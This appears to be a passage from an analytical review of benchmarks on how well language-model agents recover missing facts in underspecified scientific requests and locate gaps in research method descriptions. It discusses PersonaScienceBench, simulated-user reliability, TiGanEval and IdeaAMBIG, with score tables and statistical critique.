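If a request leaves out five facts and the agent recovers four of them, fact recovery is 80%. Task performance is a separate measure, the average score across all five benchmarks. The table gives results for eight models and their ranks among the 23, with task performance averaged over the four profiles.

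| Model | Task performance | Rank | Fact recovery | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.55% | 1 | 98.95% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 48.17% | 2 | 75.24% | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.09% | 3 | 93.92% | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.23% | 4 | 88.86% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44.72% | 5 | 95.17% | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.23% | 12 | 91.59% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.98% | 17 | 90.01% | 5 |
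| GPT-5 nano | 15.55% | 23 | 63.26% | 23 |

The rank correlation between task performance and fact recovery, calculated from the published results for all 23 models, is about 0.55. Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 16 points higher than the older Gemini 3 Flash on task performance but 15 points lower on fact recovery. This is one of the more reliable comparisons, because the researchers used the same procedure for both models and the 95% intervals don't overlap on either measure.

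Other comparisons are weaker. The intervals for fact recovery run from 77% to 98% for GPT-6 Astra and from 84% to almost 100% for Fable 5.1, so we can't tell which model is better at it. Opus 5.5 has a much narrower interval, partly because the calculation treats conversations about the same task as separate evidence.

The low overall scores have several causes unrelated to asking questions. DiscoveryBench, for instance, multiplies partial scores for a hypothesis's context, variables and relationships, so a hypothesis that scores 80% on each gets 51% overall (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). GPT-6 Astra scored 15% to 20% on tasks in the social sciences and humanities, all of which come from DiscoveryBench. The model scored 66% to 77% in the physical sciences and engineering, where SciConvBench supplies 34 of the 63 tasks.

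These results therefore don't show that Opus 5.5 recovered 99% of the facts and then failed half of the same tasks. Each model's scores on the SciConvBench tasks alone would show how often recovering the facts led to a correct specification, but the main results and appendices don't include these scores.

### Why 95% recovery can mean 77% of cases

Fact recovery gives partial credit, unlike the all-or-nothing rates of Somasekharan and colleagues. With an independent 95% chance of recovering each of five facts, a model recovers all five in

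0.95⁵ = 0.77

or 77% of cases. At GPT-6 Astra's 88.86%, the same calculation gives 55%.

Real omissions may not be independent. A model that recovers 95% of the facts misses an average of 0.25 facts per five-fact case. If it never misses more than one fact in a case, 25% of the cases are incomplete. If it misses either all five or none, only 5% are. So a model with 95% fact recovery could recover every fact in anywhere from 75% to 95% of such cases.

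To count toward the earlier rates, a final specification also had to preserve the user's task, so subtracting those rates from the new figures would not measure progress. Comparisons within PersonaScienceBench are safer, and they don't show steady improvement in every model family. Sonnet 5.5 recovered more than Sonnet 5 (95% versus 90%), but Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered less than Gemini 3 Flash.

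An agent can also obtain every required fact and still fail. With the four profiles, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra had obtained every required fact in 20.0% to 41.7% of its failures on missing-information cases, depending on the profile. With no profile, none of its failures were of this kind. The paper doesn't explain these failures, but an agent can learn a value and leave it out of the specification, or add a requirement that changes the task.

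These percentages probably describe only a few conversations. The paper doesn't report how many of the 40 SciConvBench tasks are missing-information cases. If the split matches the full benchmark, about 20 are, and GPT-6 Astra failed only some of those.

### Two conversations about a shaft

One of the SciConvBench tasks asks for the diameter of a solid shaft that must not twist too far, but gives no numbers. The smallest acceptable diameter is

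d = [32TL/(πGφ)]^(1/4)

Here T is the torque on the shaft, L is its length, G is the shear modulus (how strongly the material resists shear), and φ is the largest allowed twist in radians.

GPT-6 Astra discussed this task with a simulated retired teacher, an extra profile that Wu and colleagues used only for examples. Its first four questions were about the torque, length, allowed twist and shear modulus. Its fifth was whether "shear loading" meant an additional force, and the teacher said it didn't. The values were 1,000,000 N·mm, 1,500 mm, 0.75° and 25,939.8 MPa, which give a diameter of about 82 mm.

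In the conversation with no profile, GPT-6 Astra asked only whether to derive a formula or calculate a number, and the researcher replied with all four values. Both conversations received full marks, although the one with the teacher's profile is much better evidence that the agent can work out what is missing. The profile can't explain why the opening questions differed, because the agent asked them before the researcher had written anything.

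A model that gives fuller answers when it plays the researcher can therefore raise its own fact recovery. Gemini 3 Flash may have beaten Gemini 3.7 Flash because it asked better questions as the agent or because it gave fuller answers as the researcher, and these results don't show which. Running every agent with the same simulated researcher would help distinguish the two explanations.

An audit in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* shows that a simulated user can reveal too much even under strict instructions. It was supposed to reveal one detail at a time, but 31% of its answers to one assistant and 20% of its answers to another contained two or more hidden details. The assistants usually asked about a topic, and the simulated user gave several details about it but rarely volunteered anything off the topic.

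In the original SciConvBench, changing the model that played the user had only a moderate effect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's final resolution rate ranged from 72.5% to 78.8%.

### How much the researcher's personality matters

The profiles clearly changed how much GPT-6 Astra wrote. It wrote about 1,120 more tokens (words or parts of words) per conversation with the agronomist than with the researcher who had no profile, and about 610 more with the engineer. But the share of missing items it asked about differed by less than 5 percentage points between any two profiles, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

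Average task performance was also highest with the engineer. In the physical sciences and engineering, GPT-6 Astra scored 77% with the engineer and 67% with no profile. The intervals overlap and the engineer's result comes from one run per task, but if the difference is real, it may be because an engineer explains technical requirements more concretely. Profiles had no consistent effect on other models. On average, they raised GPT-5 mini's task performance by 5.3 points and lowered GPT-5.5's by 5.9.

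Four simulated people may also differ less from one another than from real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative and gave complete information earlier, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

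More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. When GPT-4o played the customer, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with human participants by about 10 percentage points on average across difficulty levels. With GPT-5.1, the difference was 17 points. Results from separate groups of people differed by 8 points, so GPT-4o's gap was not much larger than the variation between human groups. The participants were acting out written instructions, so real customers might behave differently.

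*Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise found that an agent's results depend on which model plays the customer. Poor simulation can be hard to detect from the agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks whether simulated users follow their instructions, and their most common failure hardly affected the agent's score.

Direct checks on simulated users miss problems too. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing sets of checks on simulated users that had been deliberately spoiled in ten ways, such as changing their goals or making them approve broken work. Each set detected only five or six of the ten problems, and their combined scores even favored the users who approved broken work. If a simulated researcher in PersonaScienceBench sounds natural, that is therefore weak evidence that the conversation resembles one with a real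 scientist.

### When the researcher doesn't know

In the shaft conversation, the retired teacher knew the shear modulus to six significant figures. A real user would more likely know only that the shaft was aluminum. The agent could then look up the modulus, but it would still have to ask for the torque, which depends on the user's machine. Fact recovery gives these two facts equal weight.

SciConvBench and its adapted version assume that the user knows the missing requirements. Wu and colleagues note that a researcher might "misremember a detail", but their profiles leave the facts in the complete specification unchanged. A good agent should also consider whether the user can answer. For software problems, *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask relevant questions that typical users could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead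 of 5.1.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) presents TiGanEval, a benchmark that does not assume the user knows the missing requirements. Of its 64 tasks, 40 are software engineering and 24 are research tasks about devices, machine learning and online systems, so it is not a science test. In one example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a feature that retries the payment. Most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this, so a model would have to find it in the payment records instead of asking. The eight strongest models' success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when they received the user's partial instruction instead of the full requirements. GPT-5.6-Sol's fell from 64.1% to 10.9%, and reached only 29.7% after up to four submissions with feedback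 from the user. Models recovered less of the missing information on the research tasks than on the software tasks. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that running a program often exposes a missed software requirement, whereas an experiment without a necessary control can run without any error.

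## IdeaAMBIG: finding the gap in a research method

A program can also run without errors even if its author filled a gap in the method's description with a plausible but wrong guess. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether language models can find such gaps before anyone writes code. The benchmark contains 660 short descriptions of machine-learning methods, each with one gap that prevents a faithful implementation.

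In IdeaAMBIG's central task, the model has only a description of a research method and must name the gap in a single answer. By contrast, QuestBench mostly lists the possible questions, and SciConvBench provides a user to talk to.

### What counts as ready to implement

Ma and colleagues call a description ready if a competent implementer could build a faithful first version of the method without making unsupported assumptions about its core. This is a lower standard than exact reproduction. The description may omit random seeds, hardware, file paths, and conventional batch sizes and optimizer settings, and it may explicitly leave other choices to the implementer. If it names a standard component, the implementer may use the standard form.

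For everything else, the test is whether two competent people could follow the description and build materially different versions of the core method, with nothing to indicate which one the author meant.

One example concerns graph attention, in which a network calculates how much weight to give each neighbor of an item, such as the papers that cite a given paper. It computes a score for each neighbor and then applies softmax, which turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The description omits a step in between that multiplies negative scores by 0.2, but GPT-5.6-Sol judged the description ready. If two neighbors score 2 and −2, the second gets 1.8% of the weight without this step and 8.3% with it, because its score becomes −0.4.

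The omitted step is part of the standard graph attention network, so an implementer who recognized the method and used a standard library would include it automatically, while someone who copied the formula as written would leave it out. This example is harder than it first appears because a model that knows the standard method may also assume the step is there.

### Where the gaps came from

Of the 660 gaps, 163 are real, and 121 of those come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People who use a paper's code often open an "issue" there to ask how a step works, and the reply documents both the gap and its resolution. The researchers collected 4,106 closed or answered issues from 50 repositories and used language models to help narrow them down. The other 42 come from reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a published paper.

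The researchers created the 497 planted gaps from methods that had already been reproduced or carried out. A language model wrote a complete description of each method, then removed one detail, made it vague or contradicted it. Human reviewers checked both kinds of gap.

For the GitHub cases, which contain real gaps, a language model summarized each paper in 120 to 220 words, with instructions not to hint that anything was missing. A summary that short omits most of a paper, so it could easily contain gaps that the researchers did not intend.

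### A baseline of unclear size

One description comes from *Time-MoE* (2024), which presents a model for forecasting time series such as temperatures. Its mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers contain several small networks, called experts. For each data point, a router selects two of eight experts, and a ninth, shared expert always runs. To test this design, *Time-MoE* compares it with a "dense" model, in which every parameter is always in use. The size of the dense layer is matched to "the activated parameters in the MoE layer".

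It is unclear which parameters this phrase includes. The smallest version of Time-MoE has 113 million parameters, of which 50 million are active at a time. The 63 million idle ones belong to the six unselected experts in each of 12 layers, so each expert has about

63 million/(6 × 12) = 0.875 million parameters

The dense layer should have 1.75 million parameters if only the two selected experts count, or about 2.6 million if the shared expert also counts and is the same size as the others. The router adds only about 3,000, so it hardly matters.

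An implementer who leaves out the shared expert would therefore build a dense layer a third too small, which would make Time-MoE look better. In a related test, replacing the expert layers with ordinary ones raised the average forecasting error only from 0.262 to 0.272, so even a modest change to the baseline could affect the result.

IdeaAMBIG has three tasks:

1. The model judges whether a description is ready to implement. Half the descriptions in this task have had their gap repaired.
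2. The model names the one gap in a flawed description and assigns it to a category.
3. The researchers tell the model what the gap is, and it proposes one way to resolve it, either a question for the author or something to look up in the code or paper.

DeepSeek-V3.2's question in the third task was whether "activated parameters" included the shared expert, the router or only the selected experts. The correct answer is the shared expert and the two selected experts. The question earned full credit because any direct answer would determine the size of the dense layer.

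### Judging, locating and asking

GPT-5.6-Sol had the best score of the 13 models on every task. The table compares it with the lowest-scoring model and with machine-learning researchers, who worked on a smaller sample of 50 real and 50 planted gaps.

| Task | Real: GPT-5.6-Sol | Real: lowest model | Real: people | Planted: GPT-5.6-Sol | Planted: lowest model | Planted: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
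| Judging readiness (macro-F1) | 67.5 | 30.0 | 91.0 | 86.4 | 37.0 | 95.0 |
| Locating the gap | 9.6% | 1.8% | 52.0% | 12.2% | 2.2% | 65.0% |
| Proposing a useful clarification | 80.6% | 53.4% | 90.0% | 96.2% | 65.3% | 97.0% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "ready" and "not ready". Here it is close to the percentage of correct verdicts. On the real set, GPT-5.6-Sol accepted 31% of the flawed descriptions and rejected 34% of the sound ones. It gave the right verdict with a fully supported reason in only 3 of 200 cases.

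Some of the weaker models' readiness scores are strangely low. A model that couldn't tell flawed descriptions from sound ones should score about 50, but only three of the 13 models beat that on the real set. The open model gpt-oss-120b accepted 61% of the flawed descriptions and rejected 78% of the sound ones, so reversing its verdicts would have made it right about 70% of the time. The repaired descriptions tend to be longer, and the extra detail may have given models more to object to. The letters A and B also changed meaning from one description to the next, so some answers may have been recorded incorrectly.

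People did far better than GPT-5.6-Sol at locating gaps but only somewhat better at asking about them. The human scores reflect the work of a small team more than that of a single expert, because a third researcher settled any disagreement between the first two.

The clearest evidence that finding a gap and asking about it are separate abilities comes from a run in which GPT-5.6-Sol had to propose a clarification without being told the gap. Its score on real gaps was 13.6%, down from 80.6% when it was told. Even then, its most common fault was asking an incomplete question. About 20% of its proposals would not have obtained all the information needed, and only 4% presupposed an answer.

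Ma and colleagues did not test the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so current scores may be higher.

### What counts as locating a gap

A model earns credit for locating a gap only if it describes the right gap and gives it the same broad and narrow labels as the answer key. The three broad labels (ambiguity, incompleteness and inconsistency) are divided into ten narrower ones. Ma and colleagues calculate the success rate for each narrow category and average these rates.

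GPT-5.6-Sol met the full standard on only 7 of the 163 real gaps, or 4.3%. Its category average is higher, at 9.6%, because rare categories count as much as common ones. If all ten categories are present, one success adds 5 percentage points to the average in a category with two cases, but only 0.2 in a category with 50. The 95% interval for the average is therefore wide, from 3.1% to 18.7%.

Looser scoring gives higher figures:

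| What the answer must contain | GPT-5.6-Sol, real gaps |
|---|---|
| Right gap and both labels, averaged over categories | 9.6% |
| Right gap and both labels, plain share | 4.3% |
| Right gap and broad label | 8.6% |
| Right gap, whatever the labels | 16.0% |
| Right gap, in a separate run without labels on 50 cases | 40.0% |

Some of the labels were probably impossible to get right. Three of the ten categories are conflicts, often between a paper and its code. For the GitHub cases, the language model that wrote the descriptions was told to include only the paper's side of a conflict. But the prompt for the locating task allows a conflict label only when the description contains contradictory claims. A model that followed this prompt would mislabel these cases even if it described the gap perfectly.

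The 40% comes from a run on 50 cases in which GPT-5.6-Sol only had to describe the gap and two people graded its answers. It probably overstates how well the model would do on the full set of 163. The model's original answers met the full standard five times in these 50 cases but only seven times in all 163. A random sample of 50 would include that many of the successes only about 3% of the time. Either the sample was unusually easy or the grading was more generous than that of Claude Opus 4.8, the LLM judge for the main results.

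The run in which GPT-5.6-Sol wrote its own clarifications also required no category labels, and it covered all 163 real gaps. Only 8.6% of its questions would have obtained the missing information, compared with 80.4% when it was given the gap. If it asks equally well about gaps it finds itself, it must have found about 11% of them (8.6/80.4), which is much closer to the 16% than to the 40%.

However, both of those lower figures depend on the LLM judge, which agreed with human graders on 86% of 100 sampled answers in the locating task (Cohen's kappa 0.72). These two numbers are compatible only if about half the sampled answers were correct, a far higher share than in the main results. We therefore can't tell from them how often the judge rejects a correct answer in ordinary use.

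Small gaps were especially hard to find. GPT-5.6-Sol located 34% of the real gaps in which a whole component was missing or undefined, but only 9% of those involving a single operation or an ambiguous phrase.

### Did the model find a different real gap?

GPT-5.6-Sol named a different problem from the one in the answer key in 108 of the 163 real cases, and a neighboring problem in another 29. The judge was told to reject such answers even when the problem was genuine.

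One description of a network that finds landmarks in images says that it divides the image into "an 8 × 8 cell grid". According to the answer key, the description omits a final layer with 65 outputs for each cell. GPT-5.6-Sol instead asked about a related detail, whether each cell measures 8 × 8 pixels or the whole image is divided into 8 × 8 cells. In a 640 × 480 pixel image, the first reading gives 4,800 cells and the second gives 64. The model received no credit, although an implementer would need to know which reading is right.

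Ma and colleagues checked all 660 descriptions for gaps that could rival the one in the answer key. Two researchers first listed up to three gaps in each description without seeing the key. They then saw the key and judged whether its gap was valid, the main obstacle and the only one of that importance. The key's gap passed in 91.4% of the real cases and 95.6% of the planted ones. The team repaired, split or removed the rest, leaving 660 descriptions.

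If the audit is right, rival gaps explain few of the model's 108 different answers. Two other results support the audit. People found the intended gap in about half the real cases, even with the labels required, and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected 34% of descriptions after the gap was repaired. The model therefore seems to raise many points that experts don't consider serious.

But the audit counts a second gap as a rival only if it would still block implementation after the first was resolved. The question about the grid might not qualify, because it could be answered by learning that each cell has 65 outputs, one for each of 64 pixels and one for "no landmark". It was still a reasonable question about the description as written. The published results also don't show how often the reviewers' first lists, made without the key, included the intended gap.

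A similar benchmark suggests that more of the rejected answers may have been valid. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) gave models a paper and its code and scored whether they found known discrepancies between the two. The researchers then checked 224 reported discrepancies that were not in their answer key and found that 67% to 94% were real, depending on the model. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for IdeaAMBIG, because a whole paper and its code offer far more to find than a short description that reviewers have checked. A similar expert check of GPT-5.6-Sol's 137 rejected answers would show how many were valid.

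Ma and colleagues also merged 50 pairs of planted gaps, so that each description contained two, and let GPT-5.6-Sol report as many gaps as it thought serious. It found at least one gap in 64% of the merged descriptions and both in 8%. When it saw the same gaps in separate descriptions and gave one answer for each, it found at least one gap in 36% of the pairs and both in 2%. In total, it found 36 of the 100 gaps in the merged descriptions and 19 in the separate ones.

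The researchers attribute the increase to the larger number of answers. But the model gave an average of 2.26 answers for each merged description, only slightly more than the two it gave for each pair of separate descriptions. A more likely reason is that each answer about a merged description could match either gap, so a second choice could also earn credit. The model may often identify the intended gap without ranking it first. A user who received three questions from an assistant might therefore get the important one more often than the single-answer score suggests.

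### Supplying the missing fact

Ma and colleagues also measured how much it helps to resolve a gap. GPT-5.6-Sol rewrote 50 descriptions with real gaps as full specifications, first from the flawed description alone and then when also given the gap, a clarifying question and the correct answer. Two people graded the results without knowing which version they were reading. The share of specifications they judged ready to implement rose from 14% to 98%.

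Nobody ran any code in this experiment, and the graders judged only the part of the method that the gap affected. The design also almost guaranteed the increase, because the model received the missing fact and the graders checked whether its specification included it. The result shows that GPT-5.6-Sol can use an answer correctly, but not that an assistant could obtain the answer.

Without help, the model recovered the missing detail in 7 of 50 cases (14%), but it made an unsupported assumption in only 3. In most of the others, it must have left the specification as vague as the original.

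Code can't be vague in the way a written specification can. In a separate test on 20 planted gaps, GPT-5.6-Sol turned both versions of the specification into small programs, and the researchers ran them.

| Programs that | Without the missing fact | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Ran | 70% | 95% |
| Passed every test | 45% | 85% |
| Implemented the intended detail | 30% | 90% |

Without the missing fact, nine programs passed every test but only six implemented the intended detail, so at least three passed with a different method. The programs implemented only single components, such as a loss function or a preprocessing rule. The researchers did not train full models or reproduce any paper's results.

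### What planted gaps can replace

GPT-5.6-Sol would have looked considerably better on a benchmark with only planted gaps. On real gaps, it failed to propose a useful clarification about five times as often as on planted ones, and its readiness score was 19 points lower. Its scores for locating gaps were closer, at 16% for real gaps and 20% for planted ones when the labels are ignored.

Realistic wording doesn't remove this difference. Reviewers who didn't know which gaps were planted rated 91% of the planted ones and 93% of the real ones as realistic. But the real gaps are mostly ambiguous procedures, while the planted ones are more often missing steps. The planted gaps were also added to methods that somebody had managed to reproduce, so the rest of the description is probably clearer.

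Planted gaps can still be useful for comparing models. The 13 models rank similarly on real and planted gaps when locating the gap (a rank correlation of about 0.92, calculated from the published results) and when judging readiness (about 0.81). Their rankings differ more when proposing clarifications (about 0.46). Kimi K3, for example, came fourth on clarifying planted gaps and eleventh on real ones.

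Baumgärtner and Gurevych found the same pattern in SciCoQA. The best model found 70.0% of planted discrepancies, but no model found more than 46.7% of real ones. The two sets of scores still had a correlation of 0.94 across 22 models. A benchmark with only planted gaps may therefore rank models fairly well but overstate how many real problems they would catch.

Both benchmarks relied on reviewers or language models to decide which gaps matter. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, instead runs agents on tasks with information removed and classifies each gap by how the agents' results change. This avoids arguments about what a competent reader would infer, but a gap could look harmless because every agent makes the same wrong assumption.

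### Beyond machine learning

IdeaAMBIG covers machine learning because researchers in that field often publish their code, discuss it in public and write reproduction reports. Baumgärtner and Gurevych searched for similar records in biology and medicine and found very few reports of discrepancies between papers and code. Planting gaps is therefore the easiest way to extend such benchmarks to other sciences, but few real gaps have been reported to check the planted ones against.

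Papers in other sciences have gaps of this kind. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* with AI agents. Eleven contained at least one ambiguity that left more than one way to reproduce the work. In a closer study of one astronomy paper, 12 workable interpretations gave distances from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (about 7,000 to 11,500 light-years), and only one matched the published value of about 2.70.

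Laboratory work is a less similar case. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but managed only 50, from 23 papers. Missing information was one of several obstacles. The data needed to calculate the original effect sizes were publicly available for just four of the 193 experiments.

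IdeaAMBIG's list of routine details would also need to change for laboratory work. A programmer can usually choose a conventional batch size without changing the method, but a biologist who chooses a different cell line or incubation time may be doing a different experiment. Guesses also take longer to check in a laboratory. A programmer can often try both readings of an ambiguous step in an afternoon, while a biologist may need weeks to grow new cells.
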